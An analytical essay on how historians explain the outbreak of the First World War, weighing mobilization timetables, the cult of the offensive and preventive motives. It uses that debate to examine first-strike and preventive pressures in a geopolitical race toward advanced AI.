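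### What the belief did in July 1914

Van Evera argues that five dangers arise when states believe that offence has the advantage over defence: expansionist policy, a greater reward for mobilizing or striking first, wider windows for preventive war, diplomacy by fait accompli, and tighter secrecy. He finds all five in the July Crisis, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A state that thinks conquest is easy will want more territory, partly because it sees a chance to expand and partly because its neighbours could conquer it just as easily. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin when the Russians would be there in a few years. In July 1914, this way of thinking led states hundreds of miles from Serbia to see its fate as a matter of their own survival. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian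 foreign minister, warned the tsar that if Serbia fell, Bulgaria would follow, and Germany would then be on the Black Sea. A French commentator calculated that every Serbian soldier killed would free a Prussian one to fight France. Germany backed the destruction of Serbia when it could have backed a demand that Serbia suppress its violent nationalist groups. Van Evera thinks Russia, France and Britain would have accepted that demand.

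Some senior German officials knew the danger was exaggerated. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the foreign ministry before the war, admitted in 1910 that nobody would start a war unless Germany did. Van Evera replies that the public believed in the danger whatever the elite thought, and that public opinion pushed officials towards recklessness.

The case for pressure to move first rests mainly on what officials said about delay. They counted it in days and even hours.

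| Who | The delay | The expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joffre, French chief of staff, 29 July | Each 24 hours in calling up reservists | 10 to 12 miles of French territory |
| Conrad, Austrian chief of staff, 29 July | Any delay | A full Russian offensive against troops still assembling in Galicia |
| Yanushkevich, Russian chief of staff, 30 July | Failure to mobilize promptly against Germany | A war lost before Russia could draw its sword |
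| Moltke, German chief of staff, 30 July | Every hour before Austria mobilized | A growing Russian head start |
| Bethmann Hollweg, 1 August | Failure to keep pace with Russia | East and West Prussia, perhaps also Posen and Silesia |
| Falkenhayn, Prussian war minister | Two or three days behind Russia and Austria | Acceptable, because Germany would still finish first |

A short delay is harmless if a government can see its rival start and respond at once. French and Russian leaders doubted they could do this. Austria had secretly mobilized in Galicia in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing, and Joffre had a captured German document that mentioned "quiet measures" before mobilization. Sazonov seems to have thought that Russia could keep its own general mobilization quiet too. But on the morning it began, the German ambassador brought the Russian foreign ministry one of the red posters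 calling up reservists all over the city, and the officials there were stunned.

Governments detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to decide on a response. Van Evera estimates that the longest lead anyone could have gained was about two to four days. By Joffre's reckoning, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles of territory if it had fallen that far behind. The loss would have been serious, especially because much of French industry lay near the frontier, but it would not necessarily have meant losing the war.

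Snyder doubts that any army thought a lead of two days would bring victory. The staffs had deliberately placed their assembly areas far enough back to be safe from a sudden attack, and the powers did not all rush to mobilize when Austria delivered its ultimatum. He thinks Russia hurried mainly so that Germany couldn't crush France while the Russian army was still assembling. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". That seems about right, judging by the statements about delay. Officials clearly feared falling behind, but several of the most alarming statements come from generals pressing reluctant civilians to order mobilization, and Sazonov's explanation comes from memoirs in which he defended his own decision.

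There is more evidence for the preventive motive. When attackers have the advantage, a small change in the size of armies can decide a war, so a declining state has more to fear from waiting. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years, and was building railways in Poland that would bring its troops to the German border faster. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote in July that in a few years Russia would crush Germany by sheer numbers. He said he didn't want a preventive war, but if the conflict offered itself, "we ought not to shirk it". After the war he recalled that Moltke had urged him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. Bethmann Hollweg conceded during the war that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". In Vienna, the foreign minister and the war minister argued that Austria's position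 would only get worse.

Germany's opponents also thought 1914 was a good year for war. In Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014), Snyder explains that the powers armed in bursts, so each could be rising one year and declining the next. In 1914 France and Russia were militarily ready and committed to each other, and each feared having to face Germany alone in a later crisis.

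Diplomacy by fait accompli means acting first and leaving others to accept the result. On 8 July Kurt Riezler, an aide to Bethmann Hollweg, summed up German strategy as a fait accompli followed by friendliness towards the Entente (France, Russia and Britain). Austria's 48-hour ultimatum to Serbia fitted this approach, as did its declaration of war on 28 July, which a German diplomat said was meant to forestall mediation. When a quick attack can settle matters, such tactics look more attractive but also frighten other states more. In 1914 they left almost no time for warnings. A senior British diplomat said on 6 July that nothing very urgent was happening in Europe. Britain learned of the crisis on 23 July and was at war 12 days later. As late as 26 July, Jagow was sure that Britain would stay neutral. Van Evera believes that Germany narrowly preferred peace to a world war and might have drawn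 back if it had understood Britain's position in time. An earlier warning would have made no difference if Germany wanted the world war.

Some of the most damaging secrecy was inside the German government. The army's plan opened with a surprise attack on the Belgian city of Liège, and the general staff kept it so secret that Bethmann Hollweg, according to Van Evera, did not learn of it until 31 July. German diplomats therefore never made clear to other governments that German mobilization would bring immediate war, and Sazonov came away from talks with them believing that it would not. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, pursued peace proposals that assumed the powers could keep negotiating after they mobilized. He did little to stop Russia from mobilizing, because nobody in London knew that this step would be decisive.

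### How the timetables spread the war

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and its planners saw only one way to win. By 1905 Schlieffen had a plan to send most of the army through Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris, and then move the troops across Germany by rail to meet the Russians. Russia would need about two months to deploy fully. If both sides started on the same day, Germany would have roughly a month after overrunning northern France to finish defeating the French army and move its own troops east. Each day that Russia started ahead of Germany would shorten that month by a day.

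Germany planned to attack France first because France was closer and could attack sooner, and because the industrial region along the lower Rhine was within French reach. Moltke expected a quick decision there, whereas a campaign into Russia would be "an interminable affair". He and his colleagues also assumed that France would join any war between Germany and Russia. The Franco-German border was narrow and easy to defend, so Schlieffen had concluded by 1897 that the attack had to go through Belgium. The elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914, had planned to stay on the defensive in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Van Evera thinks keeping such a plan might have confined the war to eastern Europe.

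The German route through Belgium depended on Liège, a fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction. The Germans needed its bridges and tunnels intact, and Moltke thought they could capture them that way only by attacking at once, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. Units of the standing army were therefore to attack as soon as the mobilization order went out, while the reservists were still on their way to their depots. Other armies could in principle mobilize and wait, but Germany had no plan for doing so, and its generals did not want one because waiting would let a larger Russian and French force assemble.

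On 28 July the Russian government announced that it would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, as a warning over Serbia. The generals then told the civilians that no plan for a partial mobilization existed. They said that improvising one would throw the railways into confusion and prevent a general mobilization for a long time, leaving Russia's northern frontier open if Germany attacked in the meantime. The government then had to choose between backing down and mobilizing against both neighbours, and on 30 July it chose to mobilize.

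Britain could not easily object to Russia mobilizing. Russia's war plans were offensive, so Grey had no purely defensive preparation to suggest instead. He later wrote that he knew Sazonov would answer any request not to mobilize by saying that Germany was much readier for war and that delay was a tremendous risk.

Firm news of Russia's mobilization order reached Berlin shortly before noon on 31 July, and Germany began preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. On 1 August the Kaiser asked whether the army could go east and leave France alone. Moltke told him this was impossible because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". Germany attacked west through Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

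Some steps in this argument are weaker than they appear. Van Evera points out that German and Russian generals both seem to have exaggerated how hard it was to change their plans. The Russian generals had probably never prepared a partial mobilization because they expected Germany to join any war against Austria, and because civilian leaders might use such a plan if it existed. They may have been right about Germany. If Russia's partial mobilization was already enough to make Germany attack, as Van Evera thinks, a more flexible Russian timetable would not have kept the peace.

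### War by timetable

Taylor set out his version in *War by Time-Table* (1969). Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes Taylor's best-known verdict, that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In Taylor's account, the governments meant their war plans to deter. Each expected the threat of mobilization to make the others back down, and when nobody did, the plans went into operation and the politicians couldn't stop them. "The deterrent failed to deter," Taylor wrote, adding that there was a contemporary moral for readers who liked to find one. He was writing during the Cold War, when peace again depended on war plans meant to deter.

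Van Evera also gives the mobilization plans a large part in the disaster, but he treats them as a consequence of the belief that attackers would win, which made the plans seem prudent to Russian and German officers. Taylor's argument implies that the war might have been avoided if Germany had been able to halt its trains or send them east, even if its leaders still thought that Russia would overrun them by 1917. Van Evera's argument implies that the main danger would have remained. In his view, if the timetables had been just as rigid but everyone had known how strong the defence was, the same trains would have carried the armies to trenches on their own side of the frontier, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would soon have been forgotten.

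If Taylor is right, the danger in an AI race lies in plans that nobody can interrupt once they have started. Van Evera's argument suggests that it lies instead in a shared belief that the attacker will win, because officials who believe this will make dangerous plans with whatever technology they have.

Taylor is right only if the governments were moving toward a settlement when the timetables overtook them and were then unable to stop. There is some evidence for the first point. Diplomats were discussing a "Halt in Belgrade", under which Austria would occupy the Serbian capital and then stop while the powers negotiated. Van Evera notes that the British government and the Kaiser had endorsed it by 29 July, and Sazonov endorsed something similar the next day. The historian Luigi Albertini thought the powers would probably have reached agreement if Russia had waited longer, though H-Diplo/ISSF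 reports that Marc Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought anyone gave to the terms. The second point holds best for Germany, where mobilizing and attacking were a single operation. Even there, "imposed" is too strong, because stopping the trains once they were moving was difficult but technically possible, according to Ham in *War by train timetable*.

Van Evera's account holds only if leaders believed that attacking had the advantage over defending, acted on that belief in July 1914, and would probably have acted differently without it. He has abundant evidence of the belief, from several countries and from civilians as well as soldiers. The failure of the German, French and Russian offensives in 1914 also showed that it was mistaken. His evidence that the belief led to particular decisions is weaker. He admits that direct evidence is scarce and that he has to infer motives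 from earlier statements and from circumstances. The claim that leaders would have acted differently without the belief can't be tested, though a German government confident of holding its frontiers would plausibly have worried less about Russian railways.

He also argues that his conclusion holds whether Germany set out to start a war or stumbled into one. In the first case, the cult of the offensive explains why German leaders thought a war necessary and winnable, and in the second, it explains why they lost control. This makes the theory hard to refute from the events of July 1914 alone. It means the belief in attack could have been a major cause of the war even if the rush to mobilize was not.

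## The case that leaders in 1914 chose war deliberately

Crisis instability can explain an attack only if the attacker would have preferred peace. If the German government wanted a war in July 1914, we can explain why it began one without railway timetables or a Russian head start in mobilizing. How much we can learn from the July Crisis about pressure to move first therefore depends on Germany's intentions, which are disputed.

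The victors made Germany accept responsibility for the war in the Treaty of Versailles, but by the 1930s most historians believed that the powers had slid into it. According to *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), a set of reading notes on the debate, this view was also convenient because it let people treat Hitler as an exception in German history and made it easier to bring West Germany into NATO. The German historian Fritz Fischer broke the consensus in the 1960s.

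### Fischer and the war council of 1912

In books published in 1961 and 1969, Fischer argued that German leaders provoked a European war to dominate the continent and to protect the ruling classes from social change at home. He started from a plan of conquest that the government drafted in September 1914, a month into the fighting. He thought aims on that scale must have predated the war. Critics usually reply that war aims grow once the fighting starts.

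His second book relied on a meeting in Berlin on 8 December 1912. Austria and Serbia were close to war, and Britain had just warned that it would not stand aside while Germany crushed France. The Kaiser called in his generals and admirals. Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half, and the navy needed until the summer of 1914 to widen the Kiel canal for its new battleships. The historian John Röhl found the fullest record of the meeting in Admiral Müller's diary. In *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a debate between Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, Röhl argues that the same men carried out a carefully laid plan when the delay was over.

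Müller's entry ends with the remark that the result "amounted to almost nothing", which sceptics have emphasised. Röhl answers that the published edition of the diary left out Müller's complaint that Moltke had failed to draw the logical conclusion and propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. So the remark expressed disappointment rather than dismissal, but it is still evidence that the meeting did not decide on war.

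Thomas Otte, who wrote a 2014 history of the July Crisis, replies to Röhl that Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting and joked about it afterwards, that no systematic preparation for war followed, and that Germany did not coordinate its plans with Austria even in July 1914. Van Evera, in *Origins of World War I, Part II*, gives evidence on both sides. German newspapers ran a spate of articles about the Russian menace, which Fischer thought officials had inspired. The army brought forward the completion of its expansion from 1916 to 1914. The government stocked food for the army but not for civilians. Fischer's critics take this as proof that it planned no war, but Van Evera thinks it is consistent with the government expecting to beat France in 40 days.

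Fischer himself retreated in 1988, when he said he had never claimed that Germany planned the war for a long time. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg finds this extraordinary. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum with Jervis and other colleagues, he argues that Fischer's second book plainly says Germany's leaders had already decided on war and then postponed it.

Trachtenberg also checked Fischer's claims against the documents Fischer cited. Fischer wrote that after the 1912 meeting Bethmann Hollweg saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. But in the memorandum Fischer cited, the chancellor called the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press agitation for them. Fischer also quoted Bethmann Hollweg as admitting, on 30 July 1914, that Austria had forced Russia to mobilize and that Russia did not want war. Readers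 would take this to mean Russia's general mobilization, but Berlin did not learn of that until the next morning. The chancellor was summarizing the Russian foreign minister's excuse for the earlier, partial mobilization, which he then disputed.

The third document is Jagow's July letter, which predicted that Russia would crush Germany by numbers in a few years. Jagow concluded that Russia wasn't ready and would probably keep out, so Austria could deal with Serbia alone, but Fischer presented the letter as an argument for fighting at once. The historian Stephen Schuker, replying in the same forum, calls Trachtenberg's criticism greatly exaggerated and most of Fischer's readings convincing. Trachtenberg seems to have the stronger argument on these three documents, though discrediting Fischer's proofs doesn't show that German leaders wanted peace.

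The thesis's claim about domestic motives has held up worst. In June 1914 Bethmann Hollweg thought a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might bring down some thrones, which makes it less likely that he was using war to save the monarchy. The French historian Raymond Poidevin searched the German archives at length and found no document in which business leaders called for war.

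### What Germany would have settled for

Historians who agree that "Germany wanted war" often disagree about what the phrase means and implies. Van Evera distinguishes the possible meanings by asking how German leaders ranked the outcomes of the crisis. Austria might destroy Serbia without any other country joining in. Serbia might survive but have to suppress groups like the Black Hand, the secret nationalist society linked to the murder. Germany might fight France and Russia while Britain stayed neutral (a continental war), or fight all three (a world war).

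| Blame placed on Germany | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Serbia destroyed | Serbia curbed | Continental war | World war |
| Medium-low | Serbia destroyed | Continental war | Serbia curbed | World war |
| Medium | Continental war | Serbia destroyed | Serbia curbed | World war |
| Medium-high | Continental war | Serbia destroyed | World war | Serbia curbed |
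| Most | Continental war | World war | Serbia destroyed | Serbia curbed |

Curbing Serbia was the only compromise the other powers would have accepted. Germany would have preferred that compromise to a continental war only in the top row, so only there could pressure to move first have pushed it into a war with France and Russia that it did not want. In the next two rows, the only unwelcome surprise for Germany was Britain's entry into the war. Fischer's pupil Imanuel Geiss belongs in the second row, according to Van Evera, and the political scientist Dale Copeland belongs in the last.

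Some of German leaders' actions in the last days before the war count against the lowest rows. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's answer to the ultimatum and wrote that every reason for war had disappeared. Bethmann Hollweg made a weak attempt to restrain Austria on the morning of 30 July, and he tried to keep Britain out. But he knew by 26 July that Russia had begun military measures, and he kept pushing Austria forward for four more days. Van Evera asks what could explain that except a desire for war.

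Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, first published in 1969, used the diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, to argue that the chancellor took a calculated risk. He backed a local war in which Austria would defeat Serbia. If Russia stayed out, its partnership with France and Britain might break up, and if it fought, Germany would be fighting it sooner rather than later. A leader taking that risk has a reason to keep going after the first Russian preparations, because the other side may still back down. Trachtenberg says most historians now accept that Germany at first thought it could keep the war local. The most likely ranking is therefore somewhere in the top two rows, and the evidence doesn't allow much more precision.

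### Whether anyone lost control

Trachtenberg has argued since the early 1990s that politicians in 1914 understood well enough what their armies' plans would do, whereas Taylor's account of a war by timetable assumes they did not. About a week before the war, Bethmann Hollweg said that if it came, it would come from a hasty Russian mobilization before any negotiation. He explained that there could then be no more talking, because "we have to strike immediately in order to have any chance of winning".

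This is good evidence that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was not the victim of a plan he didn't understand. He knew the plan in outline, whatever the general staff had hidden from him about Liège. It is also one of the clearest statements of first-move pressure from the crisis. The pressure was real, but he knew in advance that one Russian step would leave him no time, and he accepted that risk when he backed a policy that made the step likely.

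The Russians' understanding of mobilization is harder to establish. Sazonov told the German ambassador on 29 July that Russian troops could stand mobilized for weeks without crossing the frontier. Van Evera thinks the Russians believed that mobilization left room for diplomacy. Trachtenberg thinks they were concealing how far their mobilization had gone, and would not have done so if they had thought it harmless. He also doubts that diplomacy was about to succeed when the armies cut it short. He thinks governments considered compromise only because of the risk of war, so they could not have negotiated first and threatened later.

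On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers that all the governments were peaceable "but control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". The remark fits Taylor's view well, but Bethmann Hollweg was speaking to colleagues who would share the blame, and his own policy had helped cause the crisis.

Fischer's school responds with evidence that German officials were delighted. When news of Russia's general mobilization arrived, a Bavarian attaché found "beaming faces everywhere" at the Prussian war ministry, and Müller wrote that the government had managed brilliantly to make Germany look like the victim. Trachtenberg counters with the Kaiser's despairing notes of 30 July and a report by Moltke's adjutant that Moltke wept the night before the news came, as he predicted a world war. Both accounts could be true, since officers who dreaded the war might still have been relieved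 that Russia had taken the first public step.

### War against a future Russia

Copeland's book *The Origins of Major War* (2000) treats the hour-by-hour sequence of mobilizations as a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war even to a local punishment of Serbia, because 1914 was perhaps its last good chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. In his account, France and Russia preferred the status quo or a negotiated settlement, and mobilized only because they rightly saw that Germany was determined to go to war within days.

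In Copeland's account, Germany acted preventively, and its enemies reacted to an attack they could see coming. A Russian general who hurried his mobilization on 30 July may have been responding to pressure to move first, but that pressure existed because German leaders had already decided that waiting was worse than fighting.

Schuker accepts most of this but objects to the word "preventive". He argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, so the danger was hypothetical. This is a strong argument against the war's justification, but it matters less in explaining why Germany fought, because a state facing a commitment problem need only expect to bargain from weakness later. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, says that German fears about a rearmed Russia do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations.

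The weak point in Copeland's argument is his claim that Germany preferred a continental war to every other outcome. A government with that preference would have had no reason to hope for a local war, yet the July documents contain a good deal of such hope. Fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 explains why Germany risked a continental war, even if it did not want one.

### Generals who expected a long war

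Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, disputed the premise of Van Evera's and Snyder's theory, that leaders in 1914 believed attackers would win quickly. He concluded that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing that the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. He argued that they neither lost control of the crisis at the end nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first.

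Much of his evidence comes from the German historian Stig Förster. The elder Moltke had concluded that railways would let every army deploy as fast as Prussia's had in 1870, so nobody would repeat Prussia's victory. In 1905 his nephew, the younger Moltke, predicted that a war against France alone would be "a long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Studies inside the general staff judged the encirclement and destruction of the French army "absolutely unachievable". The younger Moltke also decided not to march through the Netherlands because Germany would need a neutral neighbour to import goods through, which would hardly matter in a 40-day war.

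If the generals believed all this, it is hard to see why a two-day lead in mobilizing should have frightened them. Snyder disputed Lieber's argument in a published exchange, Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. The strongest answer to Lieber is that fear of a long war may make someone more anxious to win a short one. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) explains that Schlieffen's staff had to plan for a quick victory because Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined its enemies. The National Interest's *The Great War* describes professional soldiers across Europe reasoning the same way. They knew that the new weapons helped the defender, but they believed that no economy could bear a prolonged war and concluded that the war would have to be short.

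That is wishful thinking, but of a different kind from Foch's arithmetic about rifles. It also fits Snyder's 1984 finding that the German staff rigged a 1912 war game in its own favour, which it would not have needed to do if it had been confident of its offensive.

The archival evidence also covers fewer people than Lieber's phrase "German leaders" suggests. Trachtenberg notes that the research Förster built on shows only that Moltke and some other important officers expected a war of perhaps two years. Förster himself is baffled that these men neither prepared for a long war nor tried to avoid one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Outbreak of the First World War* offers a partial explanation, arguing that Germany and Austria chose risky offensives to achieve political ambitions as well as for reasons of doctrine. Standing on the defensive would not have destroyed Serbia or weakened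 Russia. Lieber has refuted the idea that the whole German high command expected to be home by autumn, but he has not shown that it felt no need to hurry.

### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Part of Lieber's argument rests on a 1999 claim by Terence Zuber, an American army officer turned historian, that the Schlieffen Plan never existed as a war plan. Using papers from East German archives, he argued that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was meant to win more money for the army. It showed how many troops a march around Paris would take, so that the government would see that the army was too small. The memorandum used units that still did not exist in 1914. Schlieffen's staff never tested it in a war game, Zuber says, and it stayed among Schlieffen's private papers and then with his daughters, reaching the military archive only in 1931.

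According to Zuber, Germany really intended to let the French attack in Alsace-Lorraine, beat them there and counterattack. It would go through Belgium to break the French fortress line only if the French did not attack. He argues that after the war, German officers excused their defeat on the Marne by inventing a perfect plan and blaming its failure on commanders who had since died.

Other specialists replied at length. In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, Zuber lists exchanges that include articles by Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Annika Mombauer, and a 2008 article by Gerhard Gross, "There Was a Schlieffen Plan", which draws on new sources. Critics accept that the memorandum had a political use but maintain that its main ideas carried over into later war plans.

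Zuber's claim matters less to the question of first-move pressure than the heat of the argument suggests. The German army invaded Belgium within days, and Moltke refused to send it east instead, which doesn't fit a plan to wait for a French attack and then strike back. Under such a plan, Russia's mobilization would have put Germany under no time pressure, and Germany would not have had to attack at once. Bethmann Hollweg had about the same number of days to act whether the troops were heading for Paris or only for the flank of the French forts. Zuber's claim does much more to undermine Fischer's picture of a general staff with an infallible recipe for victory.

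### Shared responsibility

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifted attention from Berlin to Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris. Clark argued that Austria had real grievances against Serbia, and that Russia, by protecting Serbia with French support, was challenging an interest Austria could not give up. Trachtenberg builds on Clark and on Stefan Schmidt's study of French policy to show how hard France's position had become. In October 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister and soon to be president, told the Russian ambassador that he was "not afraid" of the idea of starting a war under certain circumstances. In July 1914 Poincaré was upset to hear that Russia had advised the Serbs not to resist an Austrian invasion. On 6 August, days into the war, he thought the worst thing that could happen to France would be for Germany to accept American mediation.

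Röhl attributes the huge German sales of Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* to a longing for a past without guilt. Jervis agrees with much of Schuker's criticism of Clark and prefers Otte's history. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (2018) complains that the book's title has misled pundits into seeing the leaders of 1914 as unusually incompetent and out of their depth. That picture is wrong at least for Poincaré, who was well aware of what was happening.

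Otte stresses misjudgement. He accepts that the Germans miscalculated disastrously, but thinks this happened because they had no plan at all, whereas Röhl thinks they had a bad one. Clashes between great powers were normal, and the powers had workable habits for settling them, so Otte asks why those habits failed in 1914. Part of his answer is that Russia recovered quickly from its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, which changed the other powers' calculations. Jack Levy, a political scientist in the same debate, puts most weight on the growth of Russia's army and the fear it caused in Germany. He also suggests that Bethmann Hollweg expected Britain to intervene rather than let France be crushed, but too late to stop the first German victories.

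Fischer's view has lost support. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson 2014) describes eroding belief in full German responsibility, and one reviewer that year called Fischer's thesis "almost dead". It still has able defenders, including Copeland and Schuker. Evidence that France was willing to fight makes it harder to believe that every power except Germany was trying to avoid war, but it doesn't change the fact that Germany promised on 5 July to support Austria.

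### Everyone's favourite year

*Better Now Than Later* (Snyder, 2014) focuses on a puzzle raised by France's willingness to fight. All the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. But military strength is relative, so if Germany's chances were going to get worse, France's and Russia's were going to get better, and those two countries should have wanted to wait. Snyder thinks the case shows the limits of explaining war as a failure of rational bargaining.

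According to SIWPS's summary, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, his answer is that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations. A made-up example shows how worries about allies can make both sides prefer to fight sooner. Suppose France and Russia together have a 50% chance of beating Germany and Austria in 1914 and a 70% chance in 1917, while France without Russia would have only a 20% chance. German planners assume that France and Russia will always fight together, so they see their own chance falling from 50% to 30%. French planners think Russia is certain to fight over Serbia now but only 50% likely to join a later Franco-German war. They therefore expect a 45% chance of winning in 1917, the average of 70% and 20%, so they too would rather fight in 1914.

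The two sides can't both be right, because if the French are right about Russia, Germany's chance will rise to 0.55 and it ought to wait. Each government assumes the worst about the Franco-Russian alliance, which for Germany is that it will hold and for France is that it will fail. French leaders did have this worry, since they could count on Russia in a war that began over the Balkans but perhaps not in one that began elsewhere.

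Levy answered Snyder in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy, 2015), and there is reason to doubt that every power thought 1914 the best year for war. General Édouard de Castelnau told the French government on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion, but privately he thought the army would be in better technical shape if the war could wait a year. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, talked tough in official meetings but let Sazonov know through other channels how weak Russia was. Copeland goes further, arguing that French and Russian leaders were comparing war now with war a few days later, which was not the comparison Germany was making.

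In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy distinguishes the preventive motive from other reasons for thinking it better to fight now than later. Germany and Austria had the preventive motive, while France's reason was closer to having a reliable ally when war came.

### How rare preemption is

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three, which an essay published by the Carnegie Council lists as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the essay, such wars are uncommon because a government can rarely be sure whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

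People who think preemption is a minor danger often cite Reiter, but may forget that his list of three preemptive wars includes 1914. If Lieber is right, 1914 should be removed. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) also questions whether the 1967 war qualifies. If both were removed, only Korea would remain.

Other counts are higher because they use broader criteria. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29 per cent of 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. If Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars is roughly right, nearly all the others must be preventive. Wars also seldom have a single motive. Reiter classifies them by their main motive, which in 1914 differed between governments and changed from day to day.

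### The verdict on 1914

The evidence for preventive motives is clearly stronger. Moltke urged war in May, some weeks before the murder in Sarajevo, and Bethmann Hollweg later admitted the motive, to his own disadvantage. The motive appears in Vienna as well as Berlin. It also explains the timing, because the Russian programme was due to be completed in 1917. Some serious historians disagree. Trachtenberg cites Hew Strachan's view that Moltke's ideas about preventive war played no part in July, and Otte's view that Bethmann Hollweg gave preventive war no thought. Otte may well be right that the chancellor aimed at a local war. But it is hard to dispute that the gamble still looked acceptable because of the belief that a general war would be less bad in 1914 than in 1917.

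Preemptive fear appeared later in the crisis and below the top leadership. Levy thinks that the secret preparations Russia began on 25 July put preemptive pressure on Germany, and the generals' complaints about lost days were probably sincere. But Germany was the last continental power to formally mobilize, as Connecticut in World War I's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3* points out. Van Evera remarks that a government trying to make its enemy look like the aggressor has to give up the first move. German leaders were willing to do that, at least for a day or two, so they can't have valued the first move above everything else. Russia is a better candidate for preemption, since its generals expected a German attack and feared being caught half ready.

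Timetables mostly affected when the war came and how far it spread. In *The Marne, 1914*, which the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) reprints, Holger Herwig writes that no government mentioned an inexorable timetable when it decided to go to war, and that deployment plans took over only afterwards. His claim is too strong for Russia, where the generals' warnings about railway confusion helped turn a partial mobilization into a general one. It is more accurate for Germany and Austria. Their decisive choices were Germany's promise of support on 5 July and Austria's ultimatum to Serbia and declaration of war, and no train schedule required any of these. The deployment plans then spread the war to Belgium and France and helped bring in Britain, all within a week.

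Whether the timetables also decided *if* there was a war depends on the last two days of July. If Germany had been able to wait a week after Russia mobilized, the proposal for Austria to halt in Belgrade might have worked. That was possible only if the top row of the table is right, and even then someone had to make Austria stop. First-move pressure probably removed the last chance to avoid a war that Germany and Austria had already made likely for other reasons.

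### What each reading would look for in another race

Someone who accepts Fischer's account would ask whether any government in an AI race wants something it could get only by war. Military doctrine would matter much less. Someone who accepts Trachtenberg's account would look for the steps that each government knows its rival could not tolerate. If Washington and Beijing both know what those steps are, taking one is a choice, and the danger is that a leader will accept the risk of war in the hope that the other side gives way.

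If Copeland is right, forecasts matter, especially forecasts with a date. The German staff's date was 1917, and an official estimate that a rival will reach AGI in a given year could have a similar effect, whether or not it was accurate. Lieber's work gives reason not to rely on fear of the costs to prevent war. Moltke expected a war that would destroy civilization in Europe for decades, and he advised it anyway. If Clark and Otte are right, allies and disputes over third places, most obviously Taiwan, deserve more attention, as do each government's assumptions about who would join a war.

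In a case of preemption, we would instead expect to find officials who believed an attack was days away and would gladly have waited if convinced it was not. In 1914 such officials were more common in St Petersburg than in Berlin.

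## Whether the first state with advanced AI could disarm or dominate its rivals

Historians of the July Crisis argue over how much a lead of two to four days in mobilizing mattered. With AI the lead might be several months, and estimates of the advantage it would bring range from a few years of faster growth to permanent control of the world. A government that expected to come second would have much reason to strike first only if it believed the high estimates.

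The high estimate is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a definition in which the holder can also keep that position indefinitely. A foreign government might risk nuclear war to prevent this if it thought its country's survival was at stake.

### From automated research to a disarming strike

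The argument for such an advantage starts with AI speeding up AI research. AI systems already do a good deal of the programming for their successors. If they could also choose research problems, run the experiments and interpret the results, an intelligence explosion might follow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of one have arguably begun. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

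The 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey also thought that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technological progress had at least an even chance of becoming more than ten times faster.

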